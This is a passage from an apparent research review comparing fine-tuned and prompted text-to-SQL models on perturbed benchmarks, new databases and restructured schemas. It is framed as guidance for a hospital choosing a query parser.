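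The 30-point loss on questions like "Which teachers are aged 32 or 33?" may come more from Spider's conventions than from docstrings. The question doesn't specify what to return, and the reference query returns names. A specialist has learned from thousands of examples that Spider's annotators usually want names. A prompted model that returned each teacher's number would have identified the right teachers but still failed on execution accuracy. If this explains the loss, one line in the prompt stating the convention might recover many of the lost answers, though Chang and colleagues did not test this.

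Both models cope well with most query edits, though their individual answers change more than their total scores do. Codex scores 57.8% both before and after a change of sort order, but its R is 87.4%, which means that about 14 of its 111 correct answers became wrong. About as many wrong answers became right. Picard answers "3 youngest winners" correctly, but for "8 youngest winners" it writes a query for winners whose age is 8.

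### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor among specialists

Chang and colleagues tested eight specialist models trained on Spider and reported execution accuracy for seven of them. The table lists these seven by their score on the unedited development set, and its middle three columns give accuracy after each type of edit.

| Specialist | Spider dev, % | Database, % | Question, % | Query, % | R over all edits, % |
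|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 57.0 | 22.8 | 40.3 | 51.8 | 66.9 |
| T5-large | 67.2 | 36.7 | 50.9 | 64.7 | 76.4 |
| T5-3B | 71.7 | 42.9 | 54.9 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| RAT-SQL | 72.8 | 33.9 | 50.7 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| T5-3B with value matching | 74.4 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| SmBoP | 78.0 | 50.0 | 58.1 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Picard | 79.3 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 |

Within the T5 family, which includes Picard, models with higher benchmark scores are also more accurate after every type of edit. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern for most image shifts. A hospital choosing between two sizes of the same specialist model could reasonably pick the one with the better Spider score.

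Benchmark scores predict accuracy after edits less reliably when the models differ in design. RAT-SQL scores about a point higher than T5-3B before database edits and nine points lower after them. SmBoP, which builds a query from its smallest parts up, scores 76.6% on the questions before they are edited, slightly above Picard's 76.0%, but about seven points below Picard afterward. Picard overtakes SmBoP on five of the 17 kinds of edit, and SmBoP overtakes Picard on one, a change of sort order.

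Value matching explains some of these differences. T5-3B with value matching differs from plain T5-3B only in that a program searches the stored values for words from the question and adds any matches to the input. This raised accuracy on reworded values from 35.8% to 46.4%, because the input then included the database's spelling of those values. On questions that imply a column through their phrasing, it lowered R from 74.5% to 71.9%.

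A parser's robustness also seems to depend on the order in which it builds its query. GraPPa, the eighth specialist, doesn't predict values, so Chang and colleagues scored it only by exact set match. It uses the same encoder as SmBoP and has a similar exact-match score on Spider (73.4% against 74.7%), but it starts with the query's overall structure, while SmBoP starts with column names. After database edits, SmBoP scored 45.8% and GraPPa 36.0%. After question edits, GraPPa was slightly ahead, with 57.3% to SmBoP's 56.7%. Chang and colleagues think that starting with column names helps a parser connect them to the question, and that starting with the structure protects it against rewording.

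The seven specialists in the table also provide a rough baseline for effective robustness. When a straight line is fitted to their accuracy before and after the edits, Codex is about 15 points above the line for database edits and within a point of it for question and query edits. Over all 17 kinds of edit, Codex is about 3 points above the line and Picard is 2.5. The baseline is weak because five of its seven points are T5 models. Codex was also not trained on Spider, so Shi and colleagues' objection to the CLIP results applies here too. The result for database edits is more secure because Codex also has the higher plain accuracy there.

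### CodeS and the return of the specialist's lead

Picard and Codex are old models. In *CodeS*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a newer specialist from StarCoder, a general model for program code. They continued its pretraining on 21.5 gigabytes of text, about half of it related to SQL, and then fine-tuned it on Spider. Before the model answers each question, one program removes tables and columns that look irrelevant, and another retrieves stored values that resemble words in the question.

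| Model | Spider dev, % | Spider-Syn, % | Spider-Realistic, % | Spider-DK, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard | 79.3 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 62.5 |
| CodeS, 7 billion parameters | 85.4 | 76.9 | 82.9 | 72.0 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | – | 58.6 | 63.4 | 62.6 |

CodeS scored six points higher than Picard on Spider and seven to twelve points higher on the edited sets, so its higher Spider score was a fair guide to its accuracy after these edits. The prompted models stayed behind CodeS on the edited sets. SQL-PaLM, prompted with solved examples, trailed it by 2.7 points on Spider and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the three edited sets.

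ChatGPT ties with Picard on Spider-DK but trails it by 11 points on Spider-Syn. One reason may be that Spider-DK requires general knowledge, such as the fact that "US" and "USA" are the same country, and models learn a lot of that from broad pretraining.

Execution accuracy somewhat overstates the CodeS results. CodeS scores 76.9% on Spider-Syn by execution accuracy but 70.0% by the stricter test-suite accuracy. About seven queries in a hundred passed only because of the particular data in the original database.

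Li and colleagues also ran CodeS on Dr.Spider. They report accuracy only after the edits, so the drop and R can't be calculated. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 63.6% on database edits, 74.3% on question edits and 83.0% on query edits, all higher than Codex's averages. On abbreviated columns it scores 76.8%, eight points above Codex.

That last result fits Chang and colleagues' hypothesis, because CodeS, like Codex, was pretrained on a great deal of code. A specialist can apparently benefit from both broad pretraining and task training. But CodeS also adds comments to ambiguous column names where a database supplies them. If the edited databases kept a comment such as "ranking points" next to `rank_pts`, it would have undone part of the edit.

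CodeS is weakest when the database stores the same content in another form. On this test, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 46.9%, below Codex's 51.6%. The smallest CodeS model, with 1 billion parameters, outscores both at 53.9%, although it scores 7.5 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter model on Spider. This pattern resembles the inverse relations that Teney and colleagues found in image classifiers, but the evidence for it here comes from one set of 382 items.

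The strongest competitor to CodeS on Dr.Spider was ZeroNL2SQL, which combines ChatGPT with smaller trained language models. It averaged 74.9% overall, compared with 75.0% for CodeS. It was 3.5 points ahead on database edits and about a point behind on question edits. Most of its lead on database edits comes from tests that present database content in another form. Li and colleagues attribute this to a slower program for finding stored values, which matches by meaning as well as spelling. Because ZeroNL2SQL is a hybrid, its scores can't show whether trained or prompted models do better.

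### SQLoom and training on near misses

Fu and colleagues make the most striking claim of robustness for a specialist. They report that SQLoom, their fine-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters, scores 88.7% on Spider and at most 0.6 points lower on Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic and Spider-DK. Agent-based methods, most of which run on GPT-4, lose 8.8 to 12.1 points on Spider-DK and 8.9 on Spider-Syn.

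Task training alone can't explain the difference. CodeS is also a specialist, and it scores 13.4 points lower on Spider-DK than on Spider, a larger drop than any of the agents had. If SQLoom's result is right, something specific to SQLoom's training or input must be responsible.

The most likely candidate is training on near misses. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model one correct query for each question. SQLoom's training adds queries that are wrong in one place and raises the probability of the correct version relative to the wrong one. For example, if a question says "at least two", the correct fragment is `>= 2` and the near miss is `> 2`.

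Other examples begin with an edit to a training question. For example, the original question might ask how many courses each student takes, and the edited one asks only about courses with a lab section. The new query has to join the table of sections, where one course can appear several times, so it must also count distinct courses. The near miss adds the join but keeps the old count. A program then generates small databases until the two queries return different results on one of them, which confirms that they are not equivalent.

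This resembles Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment with 64 portraits, where paired pictures differed only in hair color. In both cases the examples differ in the feature that should decide the answer, so a shortcut that ignores this feature does badly in training. This could plausibly make SQLoom less sensitive to wording. Replacing the contrasts with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the score on Spider's test questions by 8.8 points, but Fu and colleagues don't report this comparison for the edited sets.

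SQLoom's input may also explain some of its robustness. It includes written descriptions of the tables and columns, which could supply the synonyms used in Spider-Syn's questions, much as Gan and colleagues' lists did. It also includes the three most similar verified questions about the same database, with their queries. Fu and colleagues don't say where the verified questions for the test databases come from. If they include Spider's development questions, SQLoom could retrieve the original version of an edited question along with the correct query, and the test would then be weak evidence of robustness. The retrieved examples added only 0.7 to 2.1 points on unedited test questions, depending on difficulty, but they could add more on the edited sets.

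The comparison with Spider's full development set also adds some uncertainty. Spider-DK has about half as many questions, and roughly half of those are unedited. In Gan and colleagues' two papers, the same RAT-SQL parser with BERT scored 69.7% on the full set and 73.3% on the original versions of the Spider-DK questions. A 0.6-point difference between Spider-DK and the full set is therefore smaller than the difference the choice of questions can make before any editing.

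SQLoom loses at most 0.6 points on Spider-DK, so it scores at least 88% there. That is at least 16 points above CodeS, although SQLoom leads CodeS by only 3.3 points on Spider. A lead that large needs confirmation from another group, because SQLoom's own developers reported it and the model learned the benchmark's conventions in training. The three sets also leave the databases unchanged, while Picard and the larger CodeS models lost the most accuracy when the database changed. Fu and colleagues did not test SQLoom on Dr.Spider's database edits, which would be more informative for a hospital with unfamiliar column names.

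The prompted side of the comparison is dated, since GPT-4 was released in 2023. Fu and colleagues tested newer general models zero-shot, including Qwen3-235B, but only on Spider's unedited questions, so their results don't show how much accuracy these models lose when the wording changes.

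## Text-to-SQL on new databases and restructured schemas

Connecting a parser to a hospital's own records changes far more than a perturbation test does. Nurses ask the questions instead of students, the schema is larger and follows different design conventions, the subject is medicine, and the database may use a different SQL dialect.

It is easy to overlook that databases use different versions, or dialects, of SQL. A MySQL query for the ten best-paid employees can end with `LIMIT 10`, but an Oracle query uses `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows an existing text-to-SQL system using `LIMIT` in a query for Oracle, and in another passing three names to an Oracle function that joins only two. Oracle rejects both queries, although they express the right idea. According to the researchers, prompted models have difficulty because they must work out the user's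 meaning and the dialect's syntax at the same time, while models fine-tuned on several dialects tend to mix the dialects up.

The new questions may also be harder. In *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models on Unseen and Unlabeled Data*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted one large synthetic collection of questions by complexity. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters answered 86.5% of the simple questions and 59.8% of the highly complex ones.

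Scoring also varies. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that programs for computing execution accuracy handle extra columns, row order and empty results differently, so the same query could pass on one benchmark and fail on another.

### Separating shift from difficulty

Suppose a specialist trained on Spider scores 85% on Spider and 55% on the hospital's questions. To find out how much of the 30-point drop comes from the shift, the hospital could train a second copy of the same base model on an equal number of its own examples. If this local specialist scores 70% on the hospital's questions, then

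30-point drop = (85 − 70) + (70 − 55)

The first bracket estimates how much harder the hospital's questions are, even for a model trained on questions like them. The second is the accuracy lost by training on Spider instead. Piccolo and colleagues' emotion study had this design, but many text-to-SQL collections are too small for it. KaggleDBQA, for example, uses real databases from the web in their original formatting, but it has only 272 questions over eight databases, according to Shi and colleagues' survey of the field.

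An easier method uses a prompted general model as a control. If the general model falls from 76% to 60% on the same two sets, it loses 16 points, while the specialist loses 30. The extra 14 points would be due to specialization, provided that pretraining exposed the general model equally to both sets. This is doubtful, because Spider has been public since 2018. If pretraining inflated the general model's Spider score, its 16-point drop overstates the effect of the shift, and the specialist's extra loss is more than 14 points.

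Memon and colleagues' results allow this comparison for 2026 models. Their new questions were easier than BIRD's. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 17 points higher on them than on BIRD, while the specialist, LuthorSQL, scored less than one point higher, so the general model's lead roughly doubled. This is consistent with specialists transferring badly to new databases, but LuthorSQL was already a weak specialist, so the result may not apply to better ones.

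### Specialists beyond their training benchmarks

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, describe a stronger specialist. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many queries and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yao and colleagues based the reward only on whether a query executed correctly, so the model did not have to copy the annotators' wording. The company behind the model gives these scores for the version with 7 billion parameters in Snowflake's *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B*:

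| Benchmark | Databases | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, test questions | Many subjects, tidy schemas | 88.8 |
| BIRD, test questions | 37 professional fields, messy values | 68.5 |
| ScienceBenchmark | Research policy, astrophysics, cancer research | 51.8 |
| EHRSQL | Electronic health records | 36.7 |
| A set labeled Spider2.0-DK | Drawn from Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider | 15.6 |

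EHRSQL is the closest of these to the hospital's case, and the model's accuracy on it is 52 points lower than on Spider. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report in their survey that ScienceBenchmark's developers created it because systems trained on collections like Spider did poorly on subjects such as astrophysics and cancer research.

However, these scores come from one model, so they can't show how much of the decline is due to shift or whether a prompted model would have declined less. Some of the lost points on EHRSQL may come from conventions in its reference queries that a model that hasn't seen them couldn't predict. Still, a nine-point lead on Spider is small compared with a 52-point difference between benchmarks, so the hospital shouldn't expect either candidate to score near its Spider result.

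On BIRD, much larger general models score only two to four points above Arctic's 68.5%. The Decoder, citing Google, reports about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A specialist trained on better BIRD data has since taken the lead. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had experts correct a set of BIRD's training questions, then used them to train ReViSQL-K2.6 with reinforcement learning. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, a benchmark with expert-verified answers, at 12% to 15% of their cost. When it wrote 16 queries per question and chose one with the most common result, it exceeded 92.96%, the human score on BIRD, while the two general models score in the mid-80s. Specialists can therefore still clearly outperform general models in 2026 on questions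 like those they trained on.

The lead is much smaller on company databases. Snowflake's *Arctic RL* reports 48.7% for a newer specialist, Arctic-Text2SQL-R2, on the company's own enterprise benchmark, against 47.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.3% for Claude 4.7. Even if the benchmark had 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score would be about 1.6 points, so this is effectively a tie. The specialist also had some advantages, since Snowflake chose the benchmark and, according to its *Arctic-Text2SQL-R2* (2026), designed the model and its training data around its own SQL dialect.

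The two results fit the pattern in the language tests by Yuan and colleagues and by Awadalla and colleagues, where fine-tuned models were far ahead of prompted ones on the training benchmark and roughly level with them elsewhere. Because the results involve different specialists and different general models, they don't measure how fast a specialist's lead shrinks.

### Spider 2.0 and its three sub-tasks

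XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is the best-known attempt to test models on databases like those of large companies. The first version had 632 problems. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a solution can take several queries and over 100 lines of SQL. The lab later removed the original setting and now offers three sub-tasks:

| Sub-task | Items | Database systems | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
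| Snow | 547 | Snowflake | Answer questions, with prepared documentation |
| Lite | 547 | BigQuery, Snowflake and SQLite | Answer questions in several dialects |
| DBT | 68 | DuckDB | Complete a software project that transforms data |

DBT differs most from ordinary text-to-SQL. Zolotarev (2026), writing for the software company JetBrains, describes an agent that has to read a project's files, work out what is broken, write the missing parts and run the code to check them.

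In early results from XLANG Lab, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of the original Spider 2.0 tasks, compared with 86.6% on Spider. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, solved 17.1% of the Spider 2.0 tasks. GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned on Spider for this test, so most of its 76-point drop probably comes from harder tasks rather than overspecialization.

Methods that had worked on Spider failed on Snow, whether they used a specialist or a general model. A fine-tuned CodeS model with 15 billion parameters scored zero, as did DIN-SQL, a prompting method that used GPT-4o. Two other prompting methods with GPT-4o scored 1.28% and 2.20%. GPT-4o reached 12.98% only inside Spider-Agent, the lab's own agent program.

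The program around a general model can matter more than the choice of model. These Snow scores come from the lab's ranking:

| General model | In Spider-Agent, % | In another agent, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78 | 38.03 (ReFoRCE) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55 | 63.80 (DSR-SQL) |
| o1-preview | 23.58 | 31.26 (ReFoRCE) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.78 | 61.43 (WindAgent) |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 53 points higher when it ran in a different agent. If the hospital compares a specialist without an agent to a general model with one, it could easily credit the general model with gains that come from the agent's ability to explore the database and correct its own queries. A fairer test would run both models in the same agent.

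By May 2026 the best Snow scores were far higher than those early ones. XLANG Lab listed a system called Native mini first at 90.31%, and two agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82.63% and 79.89%. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) gives 96.7% as the best score, citing the same website on May 8. The lab says scores may change slightly as it checks its scoring, but a six-point difference more likely reflects a new entry. The ranking shows that systems built on a general model can reach about 80%, but not which kind of model is ahead, because the names listed often don't indicate whether a team trained the model's weights.

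Part of the rise comes from changes to the benchmark rather than better SQL. XLANG Lab revised the Snow questions in July 2025 to remove ambiguities and fixed the scoring program that October.

A high score on Snow also doesn't imply a high score on the other two sub-tasks, Lite and DBT. ReFoRCE, an early leader, scored almost the same on Snow (31.26%) and Lite (30.35%), according to its developers at Hao AI Lab. But the investor Tunguz later recorded best scores of 59.05% on Snow, 37.84% on Lite and 39.71% on DBT. A vendor who quotes a "Spider 2.0 score" without naming the sub-task could therefore be off by about 20 points.

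### The same data under ten schemas

Testing a model on a new database changes the data, the questions and the schema all at once, so it can't isolate the schema's effect. Kanchinadam and colleagues kept the data and questions fixed and changed only how the data was organized into tables.

One of their two domains is a social-media service where live streams are one type of live content. A designer can give live streams their own table, or put all live content in one table and add a column for the type. To count the streams that each person has hosted, the two designs need different queries, shown here in simplified form:

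```
SELECT host_id, COUNT(*) FROM live_streams
GROUP BY host_id

SELECT host_id, COUNT(*) FROM live_content
WHERE type = 'LiveStream' GROUP BY host_id
```

Both queries return the same counts. Without the `WHERE` line, the second query also counts live content that isn't a stream and has no host. Gemini made this mistake, so its top "host" was an empty value with 2,000 live streams.

Kanchinadam and colleagues started from an entity-relationship diagram, which describes the things in a domain and the links between them without specifying how to arrange them in tables. They turned it into ten schemas that differ in how they store types, lists and links, and filled all ten with the same data. Four prompted models, with no training on the task, then answered 15 questions under each schema. For each model and question, they compared the results for all 45 pairs of schemas.

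| Model | Agreement, social media, % | Agreement, retail, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The retail questions were less ambiguous and the researchers used newer models for them, which probably explains the higher agreement.

Agreement is not accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. But disagreement does put a lower limit on the error rate. If a question has one right answer, two different results can't both be right, so every disagreeing pair contains at least one error:

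average error rate ≥ ½ × (100% − agreement)

In the social-media domain, this gives at least 9% for Gemini, 28% for GPT and 33% for DeepSeek. These lower limits are not firm, because some questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, when asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude included streams with no clips when using one schema but left them out when using another, and a user could want either result.

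The study also did not run any model twice on the same question under the same schema. Language models can give different answers on different runs, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the schema. DeepSeek answered one question correctly under one schema and incorrectly under another, although the tables needed to answer it had the same structure in both.

Answers were fairly stable for simple counts over a single link but disagreed more for questions that combined several links, such as how many of each streamer's live streams had led to at least one clip. The schemas that made answers less consistent varied by model, so a hospital can't count on one table design suiting every model. Gemini was less consistent on a schema that merged several types into a single table, while GPT was relatively consistent on that schema and least consistent on two others.

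Giving the models the diagram and a description of the schema's design reduced disagreement in the retail domain to about 10%. Few organizations have such a diagram ready, but the hospital could have someone draw one. Kanchinadam and colleagues also suggest copying the data into several equivalent schemas, running the same question on each, and treating different answers as a warning.

These tests included no trained specialist, so they show only that prompted models can lose accuracy when the schema changes. A specialist might well do worse. In Dr.Spider, storing the same content in another form lowered the score of Picard, a trained specialist, by 45 points and that of Codex, a prompted general model, by 27, though both models are old.

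Kanchinadam and colleagues cite several earlier studies that point the same way. Fürst and colleagues (2024) used real users' questions, which is rare in text-to-SQL research, and found that performance could vary significantly across three data models for the same football data. Another group found that accuracy fell sharply when they altered the schemas of existing benchmarks. *EvoSchema* (2026) examines schemas that change over time, as a hospital's would when it replaced part of its software.

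### A specialist with valid but wrong queries

In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) instead kept the schema fixed and changed the questions, the SQL or the subject. Their database records which objects an image classifier relied on, so a user can ask, for example, what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters, on 50,000 synthetic questions generated from 24 query templates.

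| Test for the fine-tuned model | Questions | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same templates | 500 | 95.2 |
| Second database, same schema, different objects | 500 | 89.6 |
| Familiar queries, unfamiliar phrasing | 182 | 45.1 |
| SQL constructs absent from training | 118 | 19.5 |

Accuracy fell by less than six points when the subject changed and by fifty when the phrasing changed. It also varied by type of phrasing, with the model answering 90% of nested questions correctly but only 12% of informal ones (the paper's example begins "yo how many") and none of those with double negatives. The model answered 23 questions on new SQL constructs correctly, 20 of them from two types that recombine familiar pieces. On the other types, it answered only three of 98 questions correctly.

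Over the 300 questions with new phrasings or constructs, 99.3% of the queries executed but only 35% were right. When a question needed a construct that was not in the training data, the model usually produced the closest template it had been trained on. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation because the output is still valid SQL. For the hospital it would be worse than an error message, because a nurse who asked for each ward's rank by admissions might get a plausible list of something else and have no reason to doubt it.

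The researchers repeated the training with other general models, and the first score turned out to be a poor guide to the last column here:

| Base model | Same templates, % | Second database, % | New phrasings and constructs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 95.4 | 90.0 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 95.2 | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 95.2 | 90.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 93.0 | 87.2 | 40.0 |
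| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 95.4 | 90.0 | 40.0 |

Four of the models score within 0.2 points of one another on the familiar templates but differ by up to ten points on the new questions. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern among their hundred BERT models, though the models compared here also have different base models. Qwen with 7 billion parameters has the lowest score in the first column and ties for the highest in the last.

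GLARE is an extreme case, since its 24 templates cover far less variety than Spider's 5,693 distinct queries. The training set was so regular that hand-written pattern rules answered 74.4% of the questions from the same templates. A specialist trained on Spider should cope better with new phrasing.

Vasu and Mangannavar also tested Gemma before fine-tuning, and it answered 0.2% of questions correctly. This is not a fair measure of prompting. Only 3.2% of its outputs were valid SQL, and the 27-billion-parameter version reached 0.6%. A general model of that size is more likely to have missed the required format than to lack knowledge of SQL, so a better prompt would probably have raised its score substantially.

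A separate check can catch some queries that run but answer the wrong question. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) evaluates two such checks. One translates the query back into plain language and compares it with the user's question. The other tests the query on small made-up inputs, as a programmer would test code. The checks flagged 64% of the errors from a state-of-the-art system, which could then decline to answer in those cases, but the remaining errors would still reach the user.

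### Estimating accuracy without reference queries

Pham and colleagues developed FusionSQL, which estimates a model's overall accuracy on a new database before anyone has written correct queries for it. The method uses embeddings, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a question and schema. The estimate is low if the embeddings of questions about the new database differ from those of the training questions in a way that was associated with low accuracy on other data.

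The method has four steps:

1. Compute embeddings for the model's training questions.
2. Draw a sample from a synthetic collection of 3.4 million questions over about 24,600 databases. Compute its embeddings, and measure the model's true accuracy on it.
3. Summarize how the two sets of embeddings differ, and repeat with other samples. A small neural network learns from 30,000 of them to predict accuracy from the summaries.
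4. Compute the same summaries for the hospital's questions, and let the network predict.

The summaries cover three kinds of difference. The first compares the average and spread of the two sets. The second looks for unusual questions. If μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate k over the training questions, the distance of a new question with embedding φ is

r = √( Σₖ ((φₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)² )

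and the network receives the mean and spread of r over all new questions. The third projects both sets onto a few dozen lines and compares the sorted positions along each, which detects changes in shape that an average would miss.

The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. WikiSQL has single-table questions, SParC and CoSQL consist of conversations, and SynSQL-2.5M is synthetic. In the last column, GPT-5 judges each query instead.

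| Training data → new data | FusionSQL | FusionSQL, model new to it | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SParC → CoSQL | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Spider → SynSQL-2.5M | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Spider → BIRD | 4.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| WikiSQL → Spider | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| WikiSQL → Spider 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 14.6 |

(The judge's errors are for the same models as in the FusionSQL column, before FusionSQL was given new models.) The SynSQL result may be too favorable, because Pham and colleagues wrote part of their synthetic collection with the tool that produced SynSQL. FusionSQL's estimates were occasionally too high on the harder targets, and for a hospital deciding whether to rely on a parser, an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate.

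The main version of FusionSQL needs a model's embeddings and its training questions. The hospital could get both for a specialist it trained itself, but not for a general model it uses through a company's website. This version could therefore estimate the specialist's accuracy but not the general model's.

Writing some reference queries may be less trouble. For a random sample of n questions and a true accuracy of p, the average error of a measured score is about

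0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, testing it on 87 questions is enough to match FusionSQL's 4.2-point error on BIRD, and 34 questions are enough to match its 6.7-point error for a new model. The hospital could use the same questions to test both candidates. Someone would have to check the reference queries carefully, though, because Alrashed and colleagues traced over two-thirds of their system's apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA to flawed labels.

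## Experiments that train and prompt the same base model

A test on the hospital's own questions would show which candidate is more accurate there, but not why. Most comparisons so far compare a small trained model with a much larger prompted one. Picard has 3 billion parameters and Codex has far more, and BOSS compared T5-large with gpt-3.5-turbo. The models in each pair also had different pretraining data. If the prompted model loses less accuracy under a shift, its size or pretraining could be the reason, and the hospital might then do better to fine-tune the larger model.

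Pretraining data can matter as much as training on the task. In *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave two general models the same zero-shot prompt. LLaMA-33B answered 42.8% of Spider's development questions correctly. CodeLLaMA-34B, a newer model of about the same size with extra training on 500 billion tokens of code, answered 68.5%. Fine-tuning LLaMA-33B on Spider's training questions raised its score to 69.1%.

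To study the effect of fine-tuning alone, researchers can take one pretrained model, fine-tune one copy and prompt another, ideally with the same examples.

### Sixteen examples for training or for prompting

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion parameters and share the same pretraining data. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers either fine-tuned each model on 16 examples from a standard dataset (RTE or MNLI) or put the examples in its prompt. They then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes models that rely on word overlap.

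The table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned model scored on HANS. A negative number means that the prompted model scored higher.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 350 million | −9 | −7 |
| 30 billion | 6.7 billion | 2 | 3 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |

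In the first row, which resembles many earlier studies, prompting looks clearly more robust. That advantage nearly disappears when both models have 30 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is well ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion, but mostly because prompting barely worked at those sizes. With RTE examples, the prompted models of up to 6.7 billion parameters all had about the same average accuracy, as they would if they were guessing.

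Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning at 30 billion parameters, but the table doesn't support this. For the table, they chose each fine-tuned model's checkpoint (a copy saved during training) by its accuracy on the original data. Fine-tuning looks better when they chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on HANS, but that method favors fine-tuning because a prompted model has no checkpoints to choose from. In a second model family, Pythia, fine-tuned models chosen by accuracy on the original data tied with prompted models at one size and led by two to eight points at the other four.

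Both methods gave unstable results. The researchers repeated each test with ten different sets of 16 examples. When the examples came from MNLI, the largest prompted model did well on HANS in only four of the ten runs. On a third dataset, where models had to spot duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

Larger fine-tuned models became more accurate on HANS as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 128, but in Awadalla and colleagues' study of question answering, GPT models became less robust with more training examples. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their own smallest models didn't improve on HANS either. Awadalla and colleagues also used a different measure, effective robustness, which can fall while accuracy on the shifted data rises.

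Accuracy on HANS sometimes changed sharply within a single training run, so the choice of checkpoint can matter a lot. Fifty labeled HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, with a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on those examples and on the full set. A hospital that fine-tunes its own parser could therefore save several checkpoints and compare them on about fifty of its own questions. Text-to-SQL checkpoints may differ less, and the hospital would then need more questions.

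These experiments show that a fine-tuned model can be at least as robust as the same base model when prompted. They are weaker evidence about specialists trained on Spider, which learn from thousands of examples and have to write a whole SQL query instead of "yes" or "no".

### One text-to-SQL model, prompted and fine-tuned

SQL-PaLM provides a closer comparison. Its developers built one version by prompting PaLM 2, a general model from Google, with a few solved examples, and another by fine-tuning PaLM 2. Li and colleagues list both versions' scores on Spider and three of its edited sets:

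| Test set | Prompted, execution accuracy, % | Fine-tuned, execution accuracy, % | Prompted, test-suite accuracy, % | Fine-tuned, test-suite accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 82.7 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Spider-Syn | 74.6 | 70.9 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Spider-Realistic | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Spider-DK | 66.5 | 67.5 | – | – |

The two versions have almost the same execution accuracy on Spider, so they can be compared after the edits without a baseline trend. The prompted version is ahead by 3.7 points on Spider-Syn, where synonyms replace the column names in the questions. That lead would be expected if fine-tuning on Spider had taught the model to match words. But the gap is only one point by the stricter test-suite accuracy, so much of the lead came from queries that returned the right result by coincidence. Overall, the scores show no clear difference in robustness.

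Fine-tuning also added almost nothing to PaLM 2's accuracy on Spider itself, whereas it helps smaller models considerably. Li and colleagues tested their CodeS models both with five solved examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning on Spider:

| Parameters | Prompted, test-suite accuracy, % | Fine-tuned, test-suite accuracy, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59.1 | 72.2 | 13.1 |
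| 3 billion | 69.7 | 78.1 | 8.4 |
| 7 billion | 71.8 | 80.3 | 8.5 |
| 15 billion | 73.4 | 79.4 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues then tried the 7-billion-parameter model on two new databases, which is close to the hospital's situation. One holds bank finances and has a table with 65 columns, some with ambiguous names. The other holds academic publications and requires complicated joins between tables. The tests have only 91 and 97 questions, so a typical score has a standard error of about five points. People also judged the queries, because a query counts as wrong under execution accuracy if it returns the right information with an extra column, such as a paper's title next to the abstract the user asked for.

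| Model | Bank, execution accuracy, % | Bank, human judgment, % | Academic, execution accuracy, % | Academic, human judgment, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS, fine-tuned on Spider | 11.0 | 73.6 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| CodeS, fine-tuned on BIRD | 12.1 | 79.1 | 34.0 | 41.2 |
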